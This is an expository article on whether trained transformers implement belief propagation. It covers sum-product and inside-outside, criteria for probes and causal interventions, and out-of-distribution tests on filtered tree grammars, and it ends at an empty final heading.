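# Do transformers learn belief propagation? Evidence from trained networks and out-of-distribution tests

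## Belief propagation, transformers and what it means to emulate an algorithm

Belief propagation (BP) is an algorithm for computing the probabilities of related variables. Each variable is a node in a graph, and neighbouring nodes exchange messages, which are short vectors of numbers, until each node can compute the probability of each of its possible values. Judea Pearl proposed the algorithm in 1982 for tree-shaped graphs, where its answers are exact. Engineers now use it to decode error-correcting codes, and several older algorithms from speech recognition and signal processing are special cases of it.

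The transformer is the neural-network design behind current large language models. Its weights start out random, and training adjusts them until it predicts missing or upcoming symbols well, so any inference algorithm it uses is learned. When researchers generate the training data from a probabilistic model they wrote, the best possible predictions are known, and for many such models BP computes them. Some trained transformers come very close to these predictions. They may have learned BP, a different procedure that gives the same answers, or a collection of patterns that works only on data like the training data. Telling these apart requires some detail about BP and the transformer, and a definition of what it means for a transformer to carry out BP.

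### Graphical models and factor graphs

A graphical model is a probability distribution over many variables, drawn as a graph whose links show which variables depend directly on each other. The graph is useful because a full table of probabilities is too large to work with. For 100 binary variables, the table has $2^{100}$ entries, and finding the probability that one variable equals 1 means adding up half of them.

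Most distributions of practical interest have much more structure than that. Montanari's *Lecture Notes for Stat 375* (2011) gives the example of a medical network with diseases in one row, symptoms in another, and a link wherever a disease can cause a symptom. A doctor sees the symptoms and wants the probability of each disease. That probability is a marginal, which is the distribution of one variable given the observations, with all other unknowns summed out.

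A factor graph makes the structure explicit by using two kinds of node. Variable nodes stand for the variables. Factor nodes stand for tables of weights, and each factor $a$ has links only to the variables that its table $\psi_a$ mentions. Writing $\partial a$ for those neighbours, the joint distribution is

$$\mu(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_a \psi_a(x_{\partial a}),$$

where $Z$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. An observation is just one more factor, with weight 1 on the value that someone saw and weight 0 on all others, so conditioning on evidence needs no separate machinery.

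### The sum-product updates

On a factor graph BP also goes by the name "sum-product", after its two operations. Every link carries one message in each direction, and each message has one entry per possible value of the variable on that link. A variable $j$ sends factor $a$ the product of what it has received from its other factors:

$$\nu_{j\to a}(x_j)\;\propto\prod_{b\in\partial j\setminus a}\hat\nu_{b\to j}(x_j).$$

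The product leaves out $a$'s own message, since otherwise evidence would bounce straight back to where it came from and count twice. A factor $a$ sends variable $j$ a weighted sum over all values of the other variables it touches:

$$\hat\nu_{a\to j}(x_j)\;\propto\sum_{x_{\partial a\setminus j}}\psi_a(x_{\partial a})\prod_{k\in\partial a\setminus j}\nu_{k\to a}(x_k).$$

Once the messages have stopped changing, the marginal of variable $i$ is the product of everything that arrives there:

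$$\mu_i(x_i)\;\propto\prod_{a\in\partial i}\hat\nu_{a\to i}(x_i).$$

The sign $\propto$ means "rescale so that the entries add up to 1". A variable connected to no factor other than the recipient sends the uniform vector.

Montanari's derivation shows that belief propagation is exact on a tree, starting from the brute-force sum and using only the distributive law, $ab+ac=a(b+c)$. Take a variable with three neighbouring factors. On a tree, removing that variable leaves three separate subtrees, and no factor touches two of them. The sum over all the other variables therefore splits into a product of three smaller sums, one per subtree, which are the three incoming messages. The same step then applies inside each subtree, down to the leaves. A message on a tree is therefore the marginal that the receiving variable would have if only the part of the tree behind that link were attached to it.

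On a tree, two sweeps, one from the leaves to a chosen root and one back out, compute each message once. The work per message depends on how many values a variable can take and how many variables a factor connects, but not on the size of the tree. If those two numbers are fixed, the total time grows linearly with the number of nodes. On a graph with loops, the separation argument fails, and the same updates generally give only approximations.

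### A worked example

*Simplicity and Complexity of Belief-Propagation* (Mossel, 2020) describes a random process on a tree. The root gets a random colour. Each child gets its parent's colour with probability $\theta$ and otherwise gets a colour chosen uniformly at random. With two colours and $\theta=0.8$, a child differs from its parent with probability 0.1, because its colour is chosen at random with probability 0.2 and half of those random choices match the parent.

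Suppose the root has three children, each with one leaf, and call the leaves A, B and C. The task is to predict the value of leaf B, which is masked, or hidden. Suppose first that A is 1 and C is also hidden.

Leaf A sends its link a vector with all its weight on the value 1. The factor on the link has weight 0.9 for agreement and 0.1 for disagreement, so A's parent receives a belief of 0.9 in the value 1. At the root this belief is $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$. One link further down, at B's parent, it is $0.9\times0.82+0.1\times0.18=0.756$, and at leaf B it is 0.705. In general, after the evidence has crossed $d$ links, the belief is $(1+0.8^d)/2$, which approaches 0.5 as $d$ grows. The hidden leaf C sends a uniform message, which doesn't change these beliefs.

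If C also reads 1, its evidence reaches the root as 0.82 for the value 1 and 0.18 for the value 0, just as the first message did. The root multiplies the two messages entry by entry, which gives 0.6724 for 1 and 0.0324 for 0, or a belief of 0.954 after rescaling. The belief falls to 0.863 at B's parent and 0.791 at B, one link further on. If C reads 0 instead, the two messages cancel and the root's belief is 0.5.

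| Leaf A | Leaf C | Belief in 1 at the root | Prediction of 1 at leaf B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hidden | 0.82 | 0.705 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.954 | 0.791 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The multiplication at the root is the most important step to check. Passing a belief along a link only makes it less certain, and many procedures could imitate that. Combining two independent pieces of evidence into a belief stronger than either is harder to get right by accident. A procedure that averaged the two messages, for example, would leave the root at 0.82.

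### Chains, grammars and unknown trees

Experiments on transformers often use two families of data, each of which has its own named classical algorithm that is closely related to BP.

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a chain of unseen states, each of which emits a visible symbol. Its graph is a line of states with one symbol hanging off each, which is a tree. The standard method for tracking the hidden state is the forward algorithm. It maintains one number $\alpha_t(j)$ for each possible state $j$ at time $t$ and updates it as each symbol $o_t$ arrives:

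$$\alpha_t(j)=p(o_t\mid s_t=j)\sum_i p(s_t=j\mid s_{t-1}=i)\,\alpha_{t-1}(i).$$

Sutton (2004), in *Understanding Why Forward-Backward is Belief Propagation in Two Easy Steps*, matches this recursion to BP term by term. The sum is the message from the previous state, the term in front of it is the message from the current symbol, and their product is $\alpha_t$. Sutton proves this by induction on $t$. A matching recursion runs backward from the end of the sequence and supplies the evidence from later symbols. Together, the two recursions make up the forward-backward algorithm, which is BP on a chain with the messages in a convenient order. According to Forney's history *The Viterbi Algorithm*, the Kalman smoother, a standard tool for tracking continuous quantities through noise, is also equivalent to sum-product.

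This example of the forward algorithm uses the earlier flip probability of 0.1 for both state transitions and symbol emissions. A first symbol of 1 gives a belief of 0.9 that the state is 1. The next state is then 1 with probability 0.82, and the next symbol is 1 with probability 0.756. If that symbol is 1, the algorithm multiplies 0.82 by 0.9 and 0.18 by 0.1 to get 0.738 and 0.018. These add up to 0.756, the probability it had assigned to that symbol, and dividing 0.738 by this sum gives a new belief of 0.976. If the symbol is 0 instead, the belief falls to 0.336. At every step, one short vector of beliefs holds all the information from past symbols that helps predict future ones.

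Grammars are harder because the tree is unknown. A probabilistic context-free grammar generates a sentence by starting from a root symbol and repeatedly replacing an abstract symbol $A$ with either a pair $B\,C$ or a word. Each replacement has its own probability. The replacements form a tree with the words as leaves, but a reader sees only the words.

It helps to look at the known-tree case first. Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, use a generative process in which a parent with value $x_u$ produces the pair of children $(x_l,x_r)$ with probability $M_{x_u x_l x_r}$, on a tree whose shape never varies. The upward BP message is

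$$\hat\nu(x_u)\;\propto\sum_{x_l,x_r}M_{x_u x_l x_r}\,\nu_l(x_l)\,\nu_r(x_r).$$

For a grammar, the counterpart of this message is the inside probability $\alpha(A,i,j)$, the probability that symbol $A$ generates exactly the words from position $i$ to position $j$. Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, compute it recursively, from shorter spans to longer ones:

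$$\alpha(A,i,j)=\sum_{i\le m<j}\;\sum_{B,C}P(B\,C\mid A)\;\alpha(B,i,m)\;\alpha(C,m+1,j).$$

Here $P(B\,C\mid A)$ is the probability that the grammar replaces $A$ with the pair $B\,C$.

The two formulas are the same except for the extra sum over $m$, the position of the last word in the left child. This sum is needed because the tree is unknown. As Goodman explains in the thesis *Parsing Inside-Out*, an inside probability sums the probabilities of all parse trees that could cover the span. A matching downward recursion computes outside probabilities $\beta(A,i,j)$, which cover everything in the sentence except the span. The product $\alpha\beta$, divided by the probability of the whole sentence, is the marginal probability that $A$ covers those words.

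A 25-word sentence has about 1.3 trillion possible binary tree shapes but only 2,600 combinations of a span and a split point, so inside-outside takes far less work than enumerating the trees. Its running time still grows with the cube of the sentence length, whereas that of BP on a known tree grows linearly. Sato proved in *Inside-Outside Probability Computation for Belief Propagation* (2007) that a generalised inside-outside computation corresponds to BP on junction trees, which are built by grouping the variables of a graph with loops. Studies of whether a transformer runs BP and studies of whether it runs inside-outside therefore address nearly the same question with different data.

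### The parts of a transformer

A transformer turns each symbol of its input into a vector and adds information about the symbol's position. It then keeps one running vector per position, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Normalisation steps also rescale the numbers. In the models that Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained, each vector has 128 entries. The vectors in BERT, a 2018 language model that Zhao and colleagues use as a yardstick, have 768.

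Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. Position $i$ computes a query vector $q_i$ from its running vector, and every position $j$ computes a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The match between query and key determines how much of $v_j$ flows to $i$:

$$A_{ij}=\mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad \text{output at } i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j.$$

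Here $d$ is the number of entries in each vector, and softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Many transformers run several of these operations, called heads, in parallel in each layer. BERT has twelve heads in each of its twelve layers.

The feed-forward layer then works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, sets negative entries to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Training sets the weights in both matrices.

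Attention can bring the evidence from one subtree to the position that needs it, as BP requires. But it delivers weighted averages, and the root in the example needed a product. One solution is to use logarithms, which turn products into sums. Each side of the tree gives the root odds of 0.82 to 0.18, a log-odds of about 1.52. The two log-odds add up to 3.03, which corresponds to the correct belief of 0.954. The feed-forward layer can also approximate multiplication directly. The architecture therefore permits BP, but the network still has to learn it. Each layer allows one round of exchange between positions, so a procedure that climbs a tree one level at a time would most naturally leave its intermediate results in successive layers.

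In masked-word training, the network predicts one or more hidden symbols from the context on both sides. In next-word training, it predicts each symbol from the earlier ones alone, and its attention is restricted so that no position can draw on later ones. On HMM data, predicting a masked symbol with BP requires messages from both directions, while predicting the next symbol requires only the forward sweep.

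Both tasks use cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct symbol. Each training target is a single symbol, never a marginal, even where the exact answer is 0.791.

### Measuring agreement with the exact answer

To see how training on single symbols can still produce the right probabilities, one needs the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution $v$ is from another distribution $u$:

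$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(u\,\|\,v)=\sum_x u(x)\log\frac{u(x)}{v(x)}.$$

For a given context, let $\mu$ be the exact marginal and $p$ the network's prediction. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,p)$ is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Averaged over the symbols that could occur there, the cross-entropy loss equals the entropy of $\mu$ plus this divergence. The network cannot influence the entropy, so minimising the loss pushes $p$ towards the exact marginal.

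Zhao and colleagues prove a version of this for grammars. On data from a probabilistic context-free grammar, the inside-outside algorithm reaches the lowest possible masked-word loss. They take this as a reason to expect that training will lead a network to the algorithm, or at least to the quantities it computes. The theorem alone supports less than that, because the loss depends only on the output probabilities, and any other procedure that produces the same probabilities reaches the same minimum.

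Experiments on synthetic data usually compare a trained network with an oracle, which is BP run with the true parameters of the data model. Accuracy can miss differences between the two, as the three-leaf tree shows. Suppose a network ignores leaf C and always assigns probability 0.705 to leaf B having the same value as leaf A. When A and C agree, its best guess for B is the same as the oracle's. When they disagree, the oracle assigns 0.5 to each value, so every guess is equally good. The network and the oracle therefore both have an accuracy of 70.5%, and no accuracy test on this distribution can distinguish them. The divergence between their predictions can, since it is 0.019 when A and C agree and 0.092 when they disagree, using natural logarithms.

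The network that ignores C is calibrated in the usual sense, but not in the stricter sense used by Garnier-Brun and colleagues. A predictor is usually called calibrated if, among the cases where it assigns a probability of 70%, the event happens 70% of the time. The network passes this test perfectly, because leaf B equals leaf A in 70.5% of cases. Garnier-Brun and colleagues also require the predicted probabilities to approximate the oracle's on each input, and the network's do not.

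### Three strengths of claim

The weakest claim that a transformer emulates BP is an output match, meaning that the network's predicted probabilities agree with the oracle's. This claim concerns only the function the network computes, and many algorithms can compute the same function. In the three-leaf tree, leaves A and C can each read 0, read 1 or be hidden, which makes nine possible inputs when B is the target. A table of nine stored answers and a brute-force sum over every assignment of values to the hidden variables both match BP on all nine inputs without passing any messages.

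A good score on held-out data from the training distribution is even weaker evidence than a full output match. Inputs that were rare in training are also rare in the held-out data, so two functions that differ only on those inputs will get almost the same score. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, note that in the easier versions of their logical-inference benchmark, the training set repeats enough information that a model could score perfectly by memorisation. Garnier-Brun and colleagues point out that when the leaves determine the root with certainty, a network can reach the best possible accuracy without fully implementing anything equivalent to BP, because approximate weights are enough to pick the one right answer. Tests on inputs from a different distribution rule out many of these alternatives, but not another exact method that gives the oracle's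 answers everywhere.

A state match is a stronger claim: the algorithm's intermediate quantities, such as the message arriving at the root, can be read from the network's activations, and they appear in the order in which BP would compute them. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen quantity from the activations at some layer. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, mentions information left over from earlier processing that later layers never use. Geiger and colleagues build a small network in which a probe finds information that, by construction, plays no causal role.

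BP poses a further difficulty because every message is a fixed function of the input symbols. If a layer still contains the input in some form, a powerful enough probe can compute the messages itself. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes more generally that an arbitrarily powerful probe measures only the mutual information between activations and a concept, or how much one reveals about the other. The informative results are therefore those where a weak probe succeeds at one layer and fails at an earlier one.

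The strongest of the three claims is a causal match, meaning that changing those quantities inside the network changes its output as the same change would in the algorithm. This requires treating an algorithm as more than an input-output function. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) defines an algorithm as a graph of intermediate values, each computed from earlier ones, in which an experimenter can replace any value and let the rest of the computation continue. Two algorithms for the same function then differ in how they respond to these replacements.

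Geiger and colleagues explain the method with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first computes $x+y$ at some internal location and then adds $z$. To test this, they run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace the activations at that location with the ones it produced on (4, 5, 6), an operation they call an interchange intervention. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be $4+5+3=12$. If the output matches the prediction for every pair of inputs, and a similar test succeeds for the location that is supposed to hold $z$, then the network has the causal structure of the two-step sum.

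Applied to BP, the operation would replace the activations that supposedly hold a message with those from another input, and the prediction should change to what BP computes with the substituted message. The three-leaf tree is too small for this test to mean much, because each message corresponds one-to-one with a leaf's value or with the final answer, so even the nine-entry table would pass. If each child has many leaves below it, its message compresses many leaf patterns into one short vector. A successful swap then shows that a single place in the network holds everything the subtree contributes to the prediction, which there is no reason to expect from a table of memorised sequences.

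Even a causal match can mislead. A message need not sit in any particular neuron, so researchers usually decide where to intervene by fitting an alignment map, a reversible function that re-expresses the activations so that one part of the result plays the role of the algorithm's variable. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* shows that if this function is unrestricted, any network can be mapped to any algorithm. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that restricting the map to linear functions does not remove the problem. Its thought experiment starts with a language model that correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects, then adds a neuron that registers the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. A linear map can still tie this neuron to the direction that controls the verb. Under intervention, the model then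 appears to choose "is" or "are" by gender, which it never does. The paper also finds such spurious features in trained models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. It concludes that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account.

Not everyone regards this as a defect in the definition. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) is inclined to accept that matching an algorithm under translation is what it means to implement it. On that view, the feeling that a network "does not really" implement some algorithm reflects a judgement about what makes a good explanation, and a good explanation should carry over to new cases. The disagreement is partly about words, but for BP it can be resolved in practice with a test. Researchers can fit an alignment map on one set of inputs, freeze it, and check whether it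 still predicts the effect of interventions on inputs of a different kind. It should if the network really passes messages, but there is no particular reason to expect this if the map has merely tied together two unrelated directions.

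## Trees with tunable structure: testing a network on data it was not trained for

The easiest way to tell whether a network has learned an algorithm or only patterns tied to its training data is to compare its outputs with an oracle's on unfamiliar inputs. This requires no access to the activations, but the inputs must be chosen well. Almost any explanation fits the results if the inputs are too similar to the training data, and the oracle may have no answer if they are too strange. Garnier-Brun and colleagues avoided both problems by building a data model whose structure an experimenter can remove one level at a time. BP gives exact answers for every version. The final version of the study was published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025.

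### A grammar on a fixed tree

The generator starts with a root symbol from an alphabet of four. The root produces a pair of children, each child produces a pair of its own, and after four generations the 16 leaves form the sequence that the network reads. Every parent uses the same table $M$ of production probabilities, with an entry $M_{abc}$ for each parent $a$ and pair of children $(b,c)$.

Four symbols can form 16 ordered pairs. The researchers assign four pairs to each of the four possible parents, and no pair belongs to two parents. A pair of siblings therefore identifies its parent with certainty. Anyone who knows these assignments can read the leaves two at a time, write down the eight parents, and repeat until only the root is left.

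A parent's four pairs are not equally likely. Writing $\mathcal{O}_a$ for the pairs that belong to parent $a$, the probabilities are

$$M_{abc}=\frac{e^{\sigma\xi_{abc}}}{\sum_{(b',c')\in\mathcal{O}_a}e^{\sigma\xi_{ab'c'}}}\qquad\text{for }(b,c)\in\mathcal{O}_a,$$

and zero for all other pairs. Each $\xi$ is an independent draw from the standard normal distribution, which makes the weights log-normal, and $\sigma$ is 1 in the experiments. A pair whose $\xi$ is one standard deviation above the mean gets about 7.4 times the weight of a pair one standard deviation below it. Some sequences are therefore far more common than others. The researchers draw the table once and then keep it fixed, so a network has the whole of training to absorb a single grammar.

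### Removing the top of the tree

The filtering level $k$ sets how much of the hierarchy survives. At $k=0$ the data come from the full tree. At any higher level, the generator draws the $2^k$ symbols at level $k$ directly from the root, each independently of the others, and produces pairs as before from there down. Each of these symbols keeps the distribution that it would have had in the full tree, given the root. To compute it, one multiplies one matrix for each step on the path down from the root:

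$$P(x_j=b\mid x_0=a)=\left(M^{(1)}M^{(2)}\cdots M^{(k)}\right)_{ab}.$$

Each factor is $M^L$ if the path turns left at that step and $M^R$ if it turns right. These matrices hold the probabilities for one child, summed over the values of the other: $M^L_{ab}=\sum_c M_{abc}$ and $M^R_{ac}=\sum_b M_{abc}$.

Filtering preserves the correlations within each block of $2^{4-k}$ neighbouring leaves and makes the blocks independent of one another given the root. There are two blocks of eight leaves at $k=1$ and eight blocks of two at $k=3$. At $k=4$ each block is a single leaf, so no hierarchy remains and all the leaves are independent given the root.

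Each filtering level $k$ has its own factor graph, in which the root connects directly to the $2^k$ symbols at level $k$. $\mathrm{BP}_k$ is BP run on that graph. It is the exact oracle for data of level $k$. On data of any other level it is a mismatched oracle, because it computes the correct answer for the level-$k$ model, which is not the model that generated the data.

A tree with two symbols, one root and two leaves shows how much two such oracles can differ. Suppose the root is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A root of 0 produces the leaves (0, 0) with probability 0.8 and (1, 1) with probability 0.2, while a root of 1 produces (0, 1) with probability 0.8 and (1, 0) with probability 0.2. In the full data, each pair of leaves determines the root. Filtering at $k=1$ draws the two leaves independently given the root. The left leaf is 0 with probability 0.8 whatever the root is, so it carries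 no information about the root, and the right leaf equals the root with probability 0.8.

| Leaves | Probability of root 0 under $\mathrm{BP}_0$ | Probability of root 0 under $\mathrm{BP}_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

When the left leaf is 1, the two oracles predict opposite root values. On full data, $\mathrm{BP}_0$ is always right and $\mathrm{BP}_1$ is right 80% of the time. On filtered data, $\mathrm{BP}_1$ still scores 80%, the best possible accuracy, while $\mathrm{BP}_0$ scores 68%.

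A network trained on the full data should therefore score 68% on filtered data if it computes $\mathrm{BP}_0$. A much simpler rule, copying the right leaf, would score 80%. If the network had learned that rule instead, its higher score would show that it does not compute $\mathrm{BP}_0$.

### The networks and their two tasks

The transformers have four layers with a single attention head each, running vectors of 128 entries, and feed-forward layers with 2,048 hidden units. The researchers matched the number of layers to the depth of the tree because they also wanted to interpret how the network works internally. Good accuracy on the root task doesn't depend on this choice. Networks with three layers learn the task from about as much data, and only those with one layer need markedly more.

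In root classification, the network sees all 16 leaves and predicts the root. A linear readout takes the concatenated final vectors of all positions and gives each possible symbol a score. In masked-leaf prediction, the network sees 15 leaves and predicts the one hidden at a randomly chosen position. The readout receives only the final vector at that position, so attention must bring all the relevant information there.

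The main runs use 131,072 labelled sequences for root classification and up to 262,144 sequences for masked-leaf prediction. Root classification takes about ten passes through the data, whereas masked-leaf prediction takes about a thousand. Garnier-Brun and colleagues attribute the difference to the missing root label, without which the network has to find the weak correlations between distant leaves from the leaves alone.

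On test data from the training distribution, networks trained on enough data identify the root of a full tree perfectly, and on filtered data they approach the accuracy of the matching oracle. They also approach the oracle on the masked task, where perfect accuracy is impossible because pairs are produced at random. The three-leaf example of a network that ignores a leaf showed that such accuracy is only weak evidence that a network has learned belief propagation.

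### Training on one level and testing on another

In the main test, Garnier-Brun and colleagues train a network on data with one filtering level and measure its accuracy on data with another. They then compare this accuracy with that of the oracle for the training level on the same test data.

They first train five networks on the root task, one for each level from 0 to 4, and test all of them on full trees. The leaves of a full tree determine its root, so 100% accuracy is possible. The four networks trained on filtered data don't reach 100%. As the number of training sequences grows, each one's accuracy levels off at the accuracy of $\mathrm{BP}_k$ on full trees, where $k$ is the network's training level.

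The reverse experiment trains the network on full trees and tests it on data of levels 1 to 4. The oracle for each level now achieves the best possible score on that level's test set, but the network again eventually reaches the same score as the mismatched oracle, here $\mathrm{BP}_0$. On the most heavily filtered data, its accuracy first rises and then falls during training, as it learns to rely on correlations that these data lack. The masked task gives the same result for a network trained on full trees and tested on all five levels.

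Shared errors are stronger evidence than shared correct answers that the network and the oracle use the same model. A mismatched oracle's errors depend on the model it assumes, so a network with a different model built in would not be expected to lose the same number of points as the oracle on all four test sets.

Still, two predictors can have the same accuracy but make different predictions. In the two-leaf example, a predictor that copies the right leaf but flips its answer a fifth of the time also scores 68% on filtered data. On full data it scores 68% again, while $\mathrm{BP}_0$ scores 100%. Matching accuracies on several test sets therefore make a coincidence unlikely, but comparing the predictions on each input is better evidence. The study gives only accuracies for the filtered test sets. In addition, every published mismatch between training and test data uses the full tree for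 one of the two, so none tests a network trained at level 1 on data of level 3.

### Exact probabilities from hard labels

The input-by-input comparison covers the training distribution and uniformly random sequences. On the training distribution, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the oracle's marginals and the network's probabilities is small by the end of training on both tasks. On the masked task, the most likely symbol and the ranking of the four symbols are also largely the same for the oracle and the network.

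Garnier-Brun and colleagues regard this calibration as strong evidence that the networks carry out exact inference, because the networks were trained only on hard labels, which give just the correct symbol. They rightly emphasize the results on filtered data, where the exact marginal of the root can spread over several symbols and so differ from the hard label. On full trees, the exact marginal puts all its probability on the correct symbol and therefore matches the label.

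Some calibration is to be expected, since the exact marginal minimises the cross-entropy loss, but that holds only for averages over unlimited data. Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, split the loss in a way that makes the difficulty visible. Let $y$ be the hard label, written as a vector with a single 1, let $\mu$ be the exact marginal and let $p$ be the network's prediction. Then

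$$-\sum_x y(x)\log p(x)=-\sum_x\mu(x)\log p(x)\;-\;\sum_x\big(y(x)-\mu(x)\big)\log p(x).$$

The first term on the right is smallest when $p=\mu$. The second averages to zero over fresh data, because the labels average to $\mu$. But a sequence that occurs only once in the training set has a single random label, and the network can lower its training loss by becoming too confident in that label.

The network can reduce its loss by memorising training sequences or by pooling evidence from many different sequences that share some structure. Only pooling leads to the oracle's probabilities, so a close match with the oracle on fresh data is real evidence that the network has mostly learned this way.

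The filtered networks also matter because neither task on full trees requires the step that was hardest to imitate in the three-leaf example, in which two uncertain pieces of evidence multiply into a stronger one. When every leaf of a full tree is visible, each upward message is certain because the pair of children determines the parent, so $\mathrm{BP}_0$ amounts to fifteen lookups in a 16-row table. When one leaf is hidden, every subtree that branches off the path from that leaf to the root is still fully visible, so its message is certain as well.

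Filtered data make that step unavoidable. At $k=2$, for example, the leaves determine the four symbols at level 2, but each symbol gives only probabilistic evidence about the root, which $\mathrm{BP}_2$ combines by multiplication. The match between network and oracle on filtered data is therefore the result that bears on whether a transformer learns to combine uncertain evidence correctly.

### Uniformly random sequences

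For a harsher test, Garnier-Brun and colleagues fill all 16 positions with symbols drawn independently and uniformly. On the masked task, they plot the network's probabilities against the marginals of $\mathrm{BP}_0$. The two remain highly correlated, but with more scatter than on the training distribution, which they attribute to the sequences being atypical. On the root task, they report that the divergence from the matching oracle stays small on uniform inputs at every filtering level.

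The oracle's calculation also works on random symbols, because every ordered pair belongs to some parent and so any string of 16 symbols has a valid tree above it. There are also exactly as many trees as strings, since the generator picks one of four roots and then one of four pairs at each of the 15 nodes above the leaves, which gives $4\times4^{15}=4^{16}$ outcomes. Drawing the leaves uniformly is therefore the same as keeping the tree and the rules from training and changing only the rule weights, so that all of a parent's pairs are equally likely.

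In a full tree, the rules alone determine the root, so $\mathrm{BP}_0$ identifies it correctly on uniform sequences too. For the network trained on full trees, agreement with $\mathrm{BP}_0$ on these sequences therefore shows that the network's parsing carries over to rare sequences, but the two share no mistakes.

The masked task is much more informative. In a uniformly random sequence the hidden symbol is independent of the other 15, so the true probability of each symbol is 0.25. $\mathrm{BP}_0$, which uses the weights of the training grammar, still assigns the symbols unequal probabilities, and the symbol it ranks highest is correct only a quarter of the time. If a network agrees with $\mathrm{BP}_0$ here, its unequal probabilities can only come from the training grammar, carried over to sequences that the grammar rarely produces.

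The extra scatter is harder to interpret. A network would produce it if it approximated $\mathrm{BP}_0$ well on sequences like those it was trained on and less well on others, or if it combined a good general method with some corrections fitted to common sequences. The size of the disagreement, and whether it grows as sequences become rarer under the training grammar, would help distinguish these explanations, but the study shows only a scatter plot and does not quantify the disagreement.

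### What kind of shift this is, and what it rules out

Each of the $4^{16}=2^{32}$ strings has a valid tree, so any of them could have appeared in training on full trees, provided that all four symbols can occur at the root. The same holds for training on filtered data. If the full tree allows a combination of symbols at level $k$, each of those symbols is possible given the same root, so drawing them independently can also produce the combination.

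Both kinds of test therefore change how likely the inputs are, but every test input could have appeared in training. This makes the comparison clean, because the oracle has a definite answer for every input, and the training loss would have determined the network's answer too, given unlimited data. It also makes the shift milder than "out of distribution" may suggest.

The 2026 diffusion study shows how easily this property is lost. Its grammar has six symbols, but each parent still has only four pairs, so 12 of the 36 possible pairs have no parent. This implies that only $(2/3)^{15}$ of all strings, or about 0.2%, have a valid tree. On any other string, the oracle's messages are zero for every symbol, so there is nothing to compare the network with. Garnier-Brun and colleagues also point out that training gives a network almost no guidance on how to treat such strings.

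The masked task can produce new kinds of inputs even in the four-symbol grammar. Training always hides exactly one leaf, so sequences with several hidden leaves are outside the training data, and BP handles them without any change. With several leaves hidden, BP would also have to combine uncertain messages inside a full tree. The researchers hid only one leaf because a single symbol already makes up 6.25% of such a short sequence.

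The roughly 4.3 billion possible strings rule out a lookup table, since $2^{18}$ training sequences cover at most 0.006% of them. Hiding one of 16 positions leaves $16\times4^{15}=2^{34}$ possible masked inputs, and hiding each position of each training sequence in turn produces at most $2^{22}$ of these, or 0.024%. Of 10,000 uniformly random masked inputs, the network could have seen at most two or three in training, on average.

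These percentages apply to uniform test sequences. Fresh sequences from the training distribution overlap more with the training set, because common sequences recur. With typical log-normal weights, the choice of a pair carries roughly 1.6 bits, compared with 2 bits if the four pairs were equally likely. A whole sequence then carries about 26 bits, which corresponds to about 67 million reasonably likely sequences. The training set is about 0.4% of that size, so an ordinary held-out test is already somewhat hard for a lookup table, and the uniform test is much harder.

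A looser form of memorization might find the stored sequence most similar to the input. The diffusion study includes a predictor of this type, which stores the training sequences and lets symbols differ from the stored ones, with a penalty for each difference. Garnier-Brun and colleagues expect it to interpolate poorly far from the stored sequences, because it contains no information about the tree.

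In the four-symbol grammar, the closest of $2^{18}$ stored sequences will typically differ from a uniformly random sequence in at least three or four of the 16 positions. If the pairs are divided among the parents at random, changing one leaf changes its parent with probability 0.8, and the change reaches the root with probability $0.8^4$, or 41%. Similar sequences therefore often have different roots, so a memory that relies on the closest stored sequence would do badly where the trained networks do well.

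The tests are also evidence against explanations based only on short-range patterns. If a network trained on full trees used only correlations within blocks of four leaves, it would resemble $\mathrm{BP}_2$, and this would be detectable from its scores on the test sets.

### How much data the match requires

None of this holds for an undertrained network, and the diffusion study describes the intermediate stages of training. Its networks receive a sequence with random noise added and estimate the original symbol at each position. BP can compute the exact answer for this task too, by treating the noisy symbols as uncertain evidence. The transformers are larger than those in the original experiments, with eight layers and vectors of 512 entries, and the trees again have 16 leaves.

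The oracle that such a network most resembles depends on how many sequences it has trained on, so any claim that "transformers learn BP on trees" applies to a particular amount of data. With 5,000 sequences, the closest match during training is $\mathrm{BP}_2$. With 12,000 it is $\mathrm{BP}_1$, and with 70,000 the network approaches $\mathrm{BP}_0$.

The case of 12,000 sequences is the most interesting for memorisation. Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained networks on separate sets of sequences from the same grammar and compared their predictions on the same inputs. Past a certain point, the predictions drifted apart, even though each network was still getting closer to the exact oracle. In a related test, they added noise to sequences and had the network restore them. It recovered sequences from its training set more often than fresh ones. So the network was approximating BP more closely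 while becoming more dependent on its own training examples.

A network may therefore combine a general algorithm with memory, having learned the lower levels of the hierarchy in a general way but relying on details of its training sequences at the top level. With 70,000 sequences, the dependence on individual examples became negligible. The original experiments used two to four times as many, with a smaller alphabet, so the effect is probably small there, though it may still contribute to the scatter on uniform inputs.

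### Limits of the tree experiments

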